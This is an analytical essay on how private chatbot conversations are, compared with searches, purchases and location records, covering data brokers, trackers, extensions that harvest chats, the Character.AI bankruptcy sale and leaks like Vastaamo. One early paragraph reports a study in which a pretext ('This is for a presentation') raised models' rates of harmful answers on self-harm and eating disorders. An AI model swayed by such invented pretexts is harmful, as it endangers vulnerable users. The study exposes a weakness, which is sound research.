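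Asking people about something directly may work better than waiting for them to bring it up. According to *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, programs have measured depression and worry with high validity from people's written answers to questions about both. Unlike a traditional search engine, a chatbot can ask such questions.

### How a conversation can mislead

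Someone reading a chatbot log can't always tell which statements are sincere. If a user named Carla writes "I'm going to leave him and he'll never find the money," she could be describing her own plan or drafting a line for a character in a short story. She might be asking for a sister who is too embarrassed to ask, and writing "I" because it is quicker. She might also ask on Monday for the best case for leaving and on Tuesday for the best case for staying, and believe neither, but anyone who read only Monday's messages would think she had decided to leave.

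People also lie to chatbots, sometimes to get answers they might otherwise be refused. Stamatis and colleagues asked several models questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, then added "This is for a presentation", which generally made the models more likely to give harmful answers. For eating disorders, the share of harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 58% to 83%. Someone who has learned this has a reason to invent an innocent purpose, and a novelist who has learned it may invent a professional one, so an observer could be wrong about both people.

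Some of what a conversation appears to reveal about a person can also come from the chatbot. If it asks Carla whether she feels trapped and she types "yes, I suppose", the log contains a statement she might never have made on her own. If the chatbot then writes a paragraph about her feeling trapped, a careless reader might attribute all of it to her.

The rest of the log helps with many of these problems. If a message is part of a story, the log will tend to contain other chapters, and if it describes Carla's sister, the age won't match Carla's. A single message can therefore be far more misleading than the full record, which is unfortunate because people are most likely to share a screenshot of one message.

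Movements and purchases are harder to fake than statements to a chatbot. Carla could type a false sentence in seconds, but to create a false record of forty minutes at a law firm, somebody would have to take her phone there for forty minutes. She could still keep a visit or purchase out of these records by leaving her phone at home or paying in cash.

Actions can also be better evidence than words of what a person will do. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". In their research review *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016), the psychologists Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb estimated that people carry out about half of their intentions. A deposit on a flat is therefore better evidence that Carla will leave in June than ten messages about leaving.

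However, Carla may describe her plan to a chatbot in February and not pay the deposit on the flat until May. A husband who wanted to stop her would much rather know in February. Statements of intention are less reliable than conduct, but they give earlier warning, and someone who has both can wait to see whether the person acts on the plan.

Some searches also state facts about the searcher outright. Paparrizos and colleagues could study pancreatic cancer only because some people had typed their own diagnosis into Bing. By Grice's account, these people probably weren't telling anyone anything, since they only wanted better results, but anyone who reads the query still learns the diagnosis. Statements are a different kind of evidence from indirect signs, and purchase and location records contain almost no statements, apart from the occasional note on a bank transfer. By this test, conversations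 differ in kind from purchase and location records, only in degree from searches, and hardly at all from diaries and letters.

### Are conversations closer to thinking than to acting?

A separate argument for giving chatbot logs special treatment is that they record thinking. The American legal scholar Neil Richards developed the idea of intellectual privacy in a 2008 article of that name and a later book. He argues that people need protection from surveillance while they are forming ideas, because they tend to avoid unpopular or eccentric ones when they know someone is watching. He would protect thinking, reading, and confidential talk with trusted people.

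Chats fit this description very well, since people use them to think, read and confide, often within a few minutes. Older records fit it too, such as diaries, which record thinking, and letters, which are confidential talk. Richards also applied his argument to search engines, because he thought a person's search history comes close to a transcript of their thinking. The argument even covers some purchases, such as books. It is a good reason to protect conversations, but it doesn't distinguish them from searches.

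For Richards, role-play and half-believed arguments are the messages that most need protecting, even though they make a log worse evidence of what somebody thinks. If Carla can't ask a chatbot for the best case for leaving without someone later treating the request as her decision, she may not ask, and she may then make a worse decision.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some of our records are literally parts of our minds. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds, and he wrote the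 address down because he accepted it as true at the time.

Few ordinary records meet these conditions. People rarely consult old diaries, letters are usually kept by their recipients, and hardly anyone relies on their search history to know what they believe. A chatbot with memory comes closer. If Carla asks it in May how much she decided to set aside for the deposit, and acts on the answer without checking, the chatbot stores that part of her plan much as Otto's notebook stores the address. It doesn't store her fear in this way, because reading about the fear in May isn't the same as feeling it. The chatbot may also have written the memory notes itself, and Carla may never have read or accepted them.

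The records that best qualify as part of an extended mind are dull ones, such as a phone's calendar and contact list. How much someone relies on a record has little to do with how much it reveals about them, and only what it reveals matters here. The extended mind may still be a good argument against deleting or tampering with things that people rely on.

Brain data is a useful comparison because people have already debated whether it is special. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed several rights, including a right to mental privacy. One reason they gave is that people have little conscious control over their brain signals, so a device could reveal things they never chose to express and may not know about themselves.

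Carla's statements fail this test because she chose to write them. The same is true of diaries, letters and typed searches. The parts of a chat that resemble brain signals are the ones she doesn't notice, such as how often she writes "I". Sehgal and colleagues found such word counts too weak to identify depressed people reliably. So on present evidence, the involuntary part of a conversation seems to be the least revealing, although better models may change that.

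Daniel Susser and Laura Cabrera disagree with the case for new rights. In *Brain Data in Context* (2023), they argue that brain data raises, at least for now, the same privacy problems as genetic testing or online surveillance. They prefer Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting where it was shared. By that theory, whether Carla's husband learns of her fear from a brain scan, a diary, a letter, a search box or a chatbot matters less than the fact that she expressed it in private and he was the person she least wanted to find out.

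## Who can obtain the conversations, and are they sold?

A husband can read his wife's chats if she leaves her phone unlocked at home. An advertiser, an insurer or a stalker who lives elsewhere needs another way to get them. They can buy locations and browsing histories from data brokers, who have sold both for years. Chats also leave the chatbot by several routes, but few of these involve a documented sale.

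### From a weather app to a data broker

Suppose Carla installs a free weather app and lets it use her location. The app may contain software from an outside company that receives the phone's coordinates and its advertising identifier, which lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. The app probably also shows adverts, and advertisers usually compete for the space in an automated auction. Just before an advert appears, an exchange sends possible bidders details that can include the identifier, the phone's position and the app or page Carla has open. Bidders that lose the auction also receive these details. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the data broker Mobilewalla of keeping data from auctions it had lost. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, estimated in 2022 that these auctions expose the average American's online activity or location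 747 times a day.

A broker gathers millions of these signals, works out where each phone is at night, and sells the results to advertisers, investors, government agencies and other brokers. The files usually contain no names, but this does little to protect Carla from somebody who already knows a few of her movements.

The FTC sued the data broker Kochava in August 2022 over location data that could reveal visits to abortion clinics, places of worship and shelters. According to the complaint, Kochava had offered a $25,000 subscription on Amazon's data marketplace, along with a free sample of one week's data from more than 61 million phones. A federal judge dismissed the case in May 2023 because the FTC had given too little detail about the likely harm, but let an amended version go ahead in February 2024.

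The case against Gravy Analytics ended faster. Gravy and its subsidiary Venntel claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. An order that the FTC made final in January 2025 bars them from selling or using data about sensitive places, with limited exceptions for national security and law enforcement. That same month, hackers published tens of millions of locations that they had apparently stolen from Gravy.

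Software that people install for protection often passes on their browsing histories. The antivirus company Avast collected its users' browsing data, and its subsidiary Jumpshot sold it to more than 100 companies between 2014 and 2020. In 2024 the FTC made Avast pay $16.5 million and banned it from selling such data for advertising. A browsing history includes many searches, because the address of a results page usually contains the words the person typed. But the address of a chat normally contains only a code, so anyone who wants the text of the chat has to copy it from the page.

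Some data brokers sell information about people's mental health. For a Duke University study published in 2023, Joanne Kim asked 37 brokers for such data on Americans. Twenty-six replied, and 11 were willing and able to sell data on conditions such as depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. One asked $275 for 5,000 aggregated counts, while others charged $75,000 or $100,000 a year for access. Several implied they could supply data that identified people. A label such as "depression" might come from a prescription, a questionnaire or a guess based on shopping, and the buyer can't tell which from the price.

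### What the chatbot company does with its copy

The company that runs a chatbot normally has the whole conversation. Most of the five companies that Christakis compared train on chats and also let human reviewers read some of them, to rate the answers or look for abuse. Cross-Border Data Forum, a policy group, says the problem he found was a lack of transparency more than misuse.

Most of the companies let users opt out of training, and that choice can also affect how long a chat is kept. In 2025 Anthropic began keeping chats for up to five years if the user allows training, compared with 30 days if they don't. Google said at the time that if reviewers had read a Gemini chat, it kept the chat for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deleted their own copy. Neither practice is a sale, but the longer a chat is kept, the longer it can be stolen, or sold if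 the company goes bankrupt.

### Do advertisers get to read the chats?

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. By April it was letting advertisers pay per click, according to Battelle Media's *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (2026). That title goes too far, because OpenAI matches each advert to the conversation, and the advertiser buys space beside the chat without seeing what is in it. When OpenAI announced the adverts in January, it promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, never to sell users' data to them, and not to place adverts near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

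Clicking on an advert can still reveal something about the chat to the advertiser. Suppose a law firm's advert appears only in chats about divorce. If Carla clicks on it, the firm can guess what she was discussing, and if she then fills in a contact form, it also has her name. Search adverts have always revealed information in this way, because advertisers choose the search terms that trigger them. Chats allow narrower targeting, so a click could reveal more, depending on how precisely OpenAI lets advertisers choose which chats their adverts appear in.

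Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose adverts and posts for them on Facebook and Instagram. The change did not at first apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Meta offered no separate opt-out, but said it wouldn't use conversations about certain topics for adverts, including religion, health, politics and sexual orientation. Carla's question about the rent on a two-bedroom flat is part of a plan to leave her husband, but it falls under none of those topics, so the exclusion would not stop Meta from using it for adverts.

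### Trackers

Websites often include trackers, pieces of code from outside companies that count visitors or measure whether adverts work. A typical tracker sends the outside company the address and title of the page. The title of a news page is a public headline, but the title of a chatbot page may summarise the user's first message, such as "Leaving husband in June".

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited the websites of 42 chatbots, including some for health, legal and educational questions. Twenty-one sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' messages word for word. Many also sent the user's email address, which can connect the conversation to a name.

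Jazlan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, show how this happens. They opened new accounts with 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and recorded everything the browser sent. Seventeen of the chatbots sent information to at least one outside company:

- Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the question and parts of the answer, in readable text, to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity is a session replay tool, which records what visitors see so that developers can find out where they get stuck.
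- Genspark also passed the whole question to Google Maps in order to display a map.
- Claude and Manus put words from the question in the page title, which then went to Intercom, a company that provides customer support software.
- Fifteen chatbots sent outside companies the address of the conversation or a code identifying it.

A tracker that receives a conversation's web address can use it to read the whole conversation if the page is open to anyone with the link. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues) found that several of the nine chatbot services tested let anyone open some conversation links. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed addresses, titles, messages or screenshots to trackers. Refusing cookies helped only a little. After a refusal, 80.8% of the outside services stayed active, according to *6 of 9 AI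 chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026).

Private modes seem to protect users better. Jazlan and colleagues observed no leaks of content or identity in the private chats they tested. But only seven of their 20 chatbots offered a private mode, and the three that sent readable conversations to Clarity were not among them.

These audits show what leaves a user's browser, but not what happens to it afterwards. A support company that receives a chat title may be bound by contract to use it only for support, and may never look at it. The audits can also miss data that a chatbot company sends from its own servers. Gemini and Meta AI contacted no outside companies in Jazlan and colleagues' test, but Google and Meta run two of the world's largest advertising businesses and own many trackers themselves, so they have less need to send data to outside ones.

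### Eight million users, and what Koi could prove

Browser extensions can take much more than a title. The security company Koi examined Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension marketed as a privacy tool. From version 5.5.0, released in July 2025, the extension inserted a script into the pages of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The script intercepted the traffic between the page and the chatbot, picked out the messages, replies and times, and sent them to Urban VPN's servers. It did this even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by removing the extension. Koi found the same code in seven more listings from the same publisher in the Chrome and Edge stores. Together, the eight listings had just over eight million users.

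The eight million figure counts installations, so the number of people whose chats Urban VPN holds may be smaller. Some users may never have opened a chatbot in that browser, and some may have had the extension in both browsers. Koi read the code that collects the chats, so the collection itself is well established.

The evidence of a sale is weaker. Urban VPN states in its privacy policy that it discloses users' AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". It also shares browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker, which turns the raw data into commercial products. Koi concludes that the conversations were sold, but it describes no buyer, price or purchased file. The Decoder, in *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats*, writes only that the company is "potentially selling" them. A sale seems likely, since brokers seldom collect data without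 a purpose, but BiScience may have sold statistics about the chats rather than their text.

More than 900,000 people downloaded malicious extensions that secretly collected ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026). One of these extensions had a "Featured" badge from Google, as did most of the Urban extensions.

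### Chats that customers can search

Better evidence of a trade in conversations comes from Lee Dryburgh, an AI specialist whose findings SC Media reported, citing The Register. Dryburgh searched a commercial platform for generative engine optimisation, the business of getting brands mentioned in chatbots' answers. His 205 searches returned about 490 different prompts from at least 435 users, in 20 sensitive categories. The platform had replaced users' identities with codes but kept the text of their prompts, which included names, birth dates, medical details and statements about immigration status.

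If the account is accurate, paying customers could read people's actual words. The number doesn't measure how common sensitive chats are in the database, because Dryburgh was looking for them. He attributes the data to free extensions that copy chats, but that doesn't prove these prompts came from Urban VPN.

Some conversations are also sold openly. The research company MFour advertises more than a million ChatGPT conversations from members of its consumer panel who agreed to share them. It can connect each conversation to the same person's web browsing, GPS-confirmed shop visits, receipts and survey answers. If Carla is on the panel, an MFour customer could therefore get all four kinds of record about her. Her chats are partly about her husband, and her consent wouldn't cover him.

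### Leaks that nobody paid for

Chatbot companies also expose conversations by accident. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but Wiz could not rule out that someone else had found it first.

Users expose some chats themselves, often without realising it. Archives can copy chats shared by link, as search engines do. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* describes how a researcher found such chats on the Internet Archive. Deleting the link doesn't necessarily remove the archived copy.

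### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI runs an app in which people talk to invented characters, including some that play therapists and doctors. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It then put its business, including users' conversations, up for auction.

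The US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, objected early. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the court filing, in which the office called the privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that Character.AI had changed it on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer. The policy allowed transfers of personal data if the company was sold. But when users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it called itself "a safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without their permission. Few users would also have read the policy. In November, Oregon's attorney general announced that the court had appointed an independent monitor to review the transfer of users' data (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*).

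The opening bid of $10 million came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

*Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contract that Character.AI and the buyer signed on 16 November. The contract depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy and user consent lapsed once the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules after that.

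Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject these terms. According to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, the planned sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. It also included IP addresses, location-related data and Character.AI's internal risk scores for users it had flagged. A buyer would therefore get the company's judgements about who was at risk, along with the conversations behind them.

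Character.AI announced the result of the auction on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs won with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney is to pay $20 million for a separate licence to some of the technology, which excludes the app and the chat histories. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the chats are moving so that users can keep their accounts. It also says that no under-18 accounts or data will go to the buyer. If so, the attorneys general have won an important concession, although some minors may have registered as adults.

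As of 5 December, the judge had not approved the sale. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the deal around the end of the month.

Whether this counts as selling conversations depends on what the buyer may do with them. If the buyer only runs the app, a new company will hold users' chats, much as a new doctor holds patients' records after a practice is sold. Oregon's Justice Department warns that a buyer could be free to resell the chats and ignore requests to delete them, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind the new owner unless users agreed to a change, perhaps in return for an incentive. The judge could settle much of this by writing conditions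 into the order.

### Memory as a ready-made profile

A broker has to analyze months of raw data to describe Carla, but a chatbot's memory already contains short notes about her. Anyone with access to her account could read a page of these notes instead of hundreds of chats.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, which Abhisek Dash and colleagues presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2026, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked. Twenty-eight percent contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information. Dash and colleagues judged that the user's own words directly supported 84% of the entries, so most of these profiles were probably more trustworthy than a data broker's guesses from shopping habits.

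Zaman and Hoque found nearly the same rate among their own donors, with over 95% of memory updates following no explicit request. They searched the message just before each update for phrases such as "remember this", in four languages and with an allowance for spelling mistakes. The search would miss requests worded in other ways, so the true figure may be slightly lower. Still, the two studies agree, which makes the finding fairly secure for the version of memory they examined. OpenAI has since introduced a system called Dreaming, which assembles memories from many conversations in the background, so explicit requests may matter even less now.

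Zaman and Hoque also found that memory sometimes recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. Carla might mention that she has slept badly since an argument, and the chatbot might note that she "has insomnia". The original chat includes the date and the reason, but someone who read only the note would mistake a bad week for a medical condition. A condensed profile is easier to use than the full log, but it is worse at distinguishing temporary states from lasting traits, which the full log could make clear.

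### Price, scale and ease of access

| Record | Seller or collector | Known price | Known scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | Kochava | $25,000 subscription | Over 61 million phones in a free sample |
| Browsing, including searches | Avast's Jumpshot, until 2020 | Varied by contract | More than 100 corporate buyers |
| Mental health data | 11 brokers in the Duke study | From $275 to $100,000 a year | Varied by broker |
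| Chats, with consent | MFour | Not advertised | Over a million conversations |
| Chats, through extensions | Urban VPN | No documented sale | Over eight million installations |
| Chats, with the whole business | Character.AI | Over $32 million | About 19 million American accounts, without minors |

Location records are by far the cheapest. If Kochava's subscription covered as many phones as its sample, it cost about 0.04 cents per phone. The winning bid for Character.AI was about $1.70 per American adult account. But that price also includes the app, the brand and the models, and the bidder takes on a business that loses millions every month, so the bid is a poor guide to what the chats alone are worth.

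A stranger can more easily buy a particular person's location records than their chats. Brokers hold location records on a large share of the population, whereas the panels and browser extensions that collect chats cover only the people who joined or installed them. The chats that reach buyers may also lack names, though people often type enough about themselves to be identified. Searches are harder to buy than locations but easier than chats. Like OpenAI, search companies mostly sell adverts and keep the text to themselves, but brokers have obtained many queries through browsing histories.

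These differences mostly disappear for somebody in the same house. Carla's husband is unlikely to pay a broker $25,000 for a file of phones, but with her unlocked phone he can get her chatbot conversations, searches, purchases and location records himself.

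## What harm does exposure of each kind of record do?

If Carla's husband reads all four records on her unlocked phone, he will learn the most about her plans from the conversation log. But once she has left, a location record showing her new flat may put her in more danger than anything she typed about her fears. The harm a record can do doesn't always match how much it reveals about someone's mind, so we need to assess the two separately.

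### Two kinds of harm, or seven

*The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2011) divides privacy harms into two kinds. A subjective harm is the fear or embarrassment that comes from believing that someone is watching. An objective harm is the unexpected or forced use of a person's information against them, as in identity theft. Calo compares the two to assault and battery in American law, where assault is the fear of a blow and battery is the blow. A subjective harm can occur even if no one is watching, and Calo counts inference as a form of watching. So someone could suffer a subjective harm just from believing that a company had worked out that their marriage was failing.

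On this account, a leak that nobody uses and the victim never hears about does no harm, because a risk of harm isn't a harm, just as a chance of a burn isn't a burn. Many of the people whose chats Urban VPN collected may therefore not have suffered any harm yet. Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, disagree about risk. They argue that a clear risk is concrete enough for a court to act on, and that it would be foolish to wait for the damage. They also sort harms more finely, into seven types:

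| Type | What it covers | How it might happen to Carla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical | Injury or death | Her husband finds her new flat and attacks her |
| Economic | Lost money or opportunities | He takes the £3,000 |
| Reputational | Lost standing | His relatives tell her bookkeeping clients that she hides money |
| Psychological | Distress or disturbance | She can't sleep after learning that he has read her messages |
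| Autonomy | Pressure, deception or fear that narrows someone's choices | She stops asking for legal advice |
| Discrimination | Worse treatment because of a group someone belongs to | A landlord turns her down as a single mother |
| Relationship | Damaged trust between people | Her son hears about the plan from his father |

Some of the worst physical harms have required very little information. Citron and Solove describe the case of Amy Boyer, whose stalker paid a data broker for her work address, went there and killed her. A work address doesn't reveal what a person thinks. Location records are probably the most dangerous of the four in the hands of somebody who already wants to hurt a person, but a conversation log is more likely to give him a reason to do it.

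### Solove on aggregation

Solove (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, calls combining scattered facts about a person "aggregation" and says it can reveal things she didn't expect anyone to learn when she gave up each fact separately. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* cites an American case about FBI rap sheets, which compile a person's arrests and convictions. The Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in the rap sheets even though much of the information was already public in various courthouses.

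This account fits searches, purchases and locations better than it fits conversations. An observer has to connect Carla's law firm visit with her lockable box and her weekends away, and she might be shocked by what the observer infers. In her chats, she has made the connections herself, so the contents of the log wouldn't surprise her, though she might be horrified to learn who had read it.

### Nissenbaum on contextual integrity

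Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity concerns exactly that. She introduced it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), and in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) she sets it out as four claims, each building on the one before:

- Privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. It isn't secrecy, and there is nothing wrong with sharing as such.
- A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as medicine, education or friendship.
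- A complete norm specifies five things: the subject of the information, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", meaning the condition under which it travels, such as consent or confidentiality.
- The norms themselves can be good or bad. To judge them, we look at the interests of the people affected, at ethical and political values, and at the purposes of the setting.

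When Carla asks a chatbot for advice, she is the sender and the main subject, the chatbot and its operator are the recipients, the information is about her plans, and she shares it to get an answer. If her husband then reads the log, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient and the transmission principle change, which is enough for an apparent violation.

Privacy norms can protect the purpose of a setting as well as the person whose information is shared there. Nissenbaum gives the example of medical confidentiality. Patients who fear a leak may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and, if they have an infectious disease, other people's. Similarly, if chatbots are a useful source of advice for frightened people, exposing one person's chats could harm others by discouraging them from seeking it.

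Contextual integrity is harder to apply where norms haven't settled. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), explains that people applying the theory then look for an older setting that resembles the new one, as when scholars compared search engines to public libraries. A chatbot resembles a library, a diary, a friend and a therapist, and each comparison brings different norms. Diamantis expects that in court the choice of comparison would favour companies, which can afford better lawyers and appear in such cases repeatedly. Chatbot users may not be able to settle the matter either. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of disabled people's disclosures to chatbots, found that participants had detailed norms for what the assistant should do with their information, but only sparse ones for the company behind it.

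Nissenbaum concedes that raw GPS coordinates seem to have no meaning and so fall outside her theory's norms altogether, even though someone can infer a visit to a clinic from them. Her theory therefore applies more easily to a conversation about an illness than to coordinates that reveal the illness.

### Is there harm if nobody finds out?

Suppose an employee of the chatbot company reads Carla's log out of curiosity and tells nobody, and she never finds out. Many people would say he has wronged her simply by knowing what she didn't want him to know.

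Calo discusses this view using the example of a Peeping Tom who secretly watches a woman in her sauna. Calo accepts that the man violates her privacy but denies that he harms her, unless she finds out or he uses what he saw. To support this, Calo imagines an inventor whose telescope shows the private lives of creatures on a distant planet, whom she can never affect. Her watching doesn't trouble Calo, although she sees as much as the Peeping Tom does. He thinks the Peeping Tom disturbs us because we know what the victim doesn't and imagine her finding out.

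The telescope example isn't a fair test because Carla trusted the company with her messages, while the creatures had no dealings with the inventor. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in his essay *Death* (1970) that betrayal by friends is bad for a man even if he never learns of it. He wrote that we are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, not the other way round.

Part of this dispute is about words, since Calo can say that the employee wronged Carla without harming her. But the dispute still affects the marginal harm argument. If being known against one's will is itself a harm, every further record that somebody reads adds at least a little harm. If it is only a wrong, reading a further record may add no harm, though it could still be inexcusable.

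Calo's harmless cases are also rarer than they seem, because he counts a negative opinion as an objective harm to the person it is about. By that standard, Carla's husband harms her if he reads the log and silently thinks worse of her. Exposure can also harm people who have nothing discreditable to hide, contrary to a common belief that Solove (2007) describes in *I've Got Nothing to Hide*. Carla has done nothing shameful or illegal, but exposure could still put her in hospital.

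### AOL's searches

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that some 650,000 of its users had made over three months, for researchers to use. It had replaced the users' names with numbers. AOL removed the file within days, but other people had already copied it.

The *New York Times* soon traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly through her searches for landscapers in her town and for people who shared her surname. She had also searched for "60 single men" and for help with a dog that urinated on everything. "My goodness, it's my whole personal life," she told the reporters, and said she would cancel her AOL subscription.

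Arnold suffered a subjective harm in Calo's sense, and a fairly mild one. Much of the file was far more intimate than her searches, yet reporters didn't find widespread blackmail or divorces, most likely because few readers had both the means and the motive to identify a particular stranger. The leak might have been much worse for a user whose husband recognised her searches, but she would have had little reason to tell a newspaper.

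### The priest's phone

One motivated reader can do far more damage with much less data. In July 2021, The Pillar, a Catholic newsletter, reported that a phone belonging to Monsignor Jeffrey Burrill had regularly sent signals from Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men. Burrill was general secretary of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, one of the most senior administrative posts in the American church. The Pillar had obtained commercial app data from 2018 to 2020 that contained no names. The newsletter identified Burrill's phone by matching its movements to places he was known to use, including his staff residence and the bishops' offices, and then traced the phone to gay bars.

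Burrill resigned just before the article appeared. His reputation was ruined, and millions of people learned about his private life. He returned to parish work about a year later and sued Grindr in 2024. Other priests were also targeted. The *Washington Post* reported in 2023 that a Catholic group in Denver had spent at least $4 million on app data to find priests who used apps like Grindr, and had passed information to bishops.

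The data contained no messages, so it couldn't show what Burrill had said or felt. But The Pillar's readers needed only the name of the app and a few addresses to judge a priest who had promised celibacy. His case illustrates what Solove calls aggregation, since the harm came from combining anonymous signals with addresses that his colleagues already knew. It also shows that the harm depends heavily on the victim's position. The same record would have done little harm to an openly gay man with a tolerant employer.

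### Vastaamo's therapy notes

Vastaamo ran psychotherapy clinics across Finland. A hacker stole its patient database in 2018, and in October 2020 he demanded about €450,000 in bitcoin from the company. When it didn't pay, he began publishing patients' records in batches of a hundred. The records included names, addresses and national identity numbers, along with therapists' notes on subjects such as affairs, abuse and suicidal thoughts. He then emailed patients and demanded €200 from each, rising to €500 after a day.

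About 33,000 people had been patients. In April 2024, a Finnish court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of the breach, more than 20,000 attempted extortions and 20 completed ones, and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. So only about one victim in 1,000 is known to have paid, and those payments came to a few thousand euros, a tiny harm compared with the distress. A lawyer for some of the victims told the BBC that relatives had contacted her firm about patients who killed themselves after the leak. Some patients were already at risk, which left them least able to bear the leak. It also makes it hard to know how far the leak contributed to the deaths.

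According to a report in the Finnish newspaper Kaleva, *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026), the Supreme Court refused to hear Kivimäki's appeal in July 2026, so his prison sentence stands, and he was wanted by then.

Piiroinen (2026), in *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*, reports that victims of the Vastaamo leak in Finland can get €1,000 to €2,000 for their suffering, depending on how sensitive their therapy data was. The country's Insurance Court had just raised the awards of 11 victims, according to Kaleva's *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia* (2026). These sums are a legal convention and don't measure the suffering, but under this scheme the leak of a patient's notes counts as a harm even if nobody took any money, and the content of the notes affects how serious that harm is considered to be.

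### Shared chats

In 2025, ChatGPT users who created a link to a conversation could tick a box to make it "discoverable", and search engines then listed those conversations. When journalists pointed this out at the end of July, OpenAI withdrew the option, saying it had made accidental sharing too easy. By then a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 conversations. Some of them exposed passport numbers, medical records and employment histories, according to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025). In August, *Forbes* found that Google had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whose share button did not warn users that this could happen.

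Many of these users had meant to show a conversation only to a friend or colleague. In Nissenbaum's terms, the conversations reached recipients the users hadn't approved. It is debatable whether OpenAI broke a norm, because ChatGPT users had technically agreed by ticking a box. But consent is only one of many possible conditions for passing on information, which Nissenbaum calls transmission principles, and a user who misunderstood the box gave only weak consent.

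News reports described embarrassing conversations, but hardly any identified victims, and none described anything like the extortion in Finland. The links carried no account names, and most of the conversations were harmless. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that health made up only 3% of the private information in the shared conversations they studied, and finances 4%. The people affected may also have kept quiet or never found out. So the incident is weak evidence of what would happen if somebody stole a chatbot company's whole database, including chats that people never meant to share and their writers' email addresses.

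### How far do therapy notes resemble chats?

The theft of therapy notes from Vastaamo is the best guide to the harm that stolen chats could do. Like therapy notes, chats can put a person's fears, secrets and plans into words. People disclose these things because they want help, and they also disclose things about partners, parents and children who never agreed to it. A thief can see what would hurt someone by reading the text, without any statistical analysis. The Vastaamo thief could therefore threaten thousands of patients at once, expecting almost any file to contain something private.

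The comparison fails in several ways, some of which make chats less harmful than therapy notes:

- Being in Vastaamo's database showed that someone had been in therapy. Having a ChatGPT account shows almost nothing, and most chats are about work, homework or dinner.
- A therapist's notes are a professional's record of what a real patient said. A chat may be fiction or a test, so its author can deny it more plausibly.
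- Vastaamo's files identified patients by name and national identity number. A chatbot account may contain only an email address, though people often type their names too.

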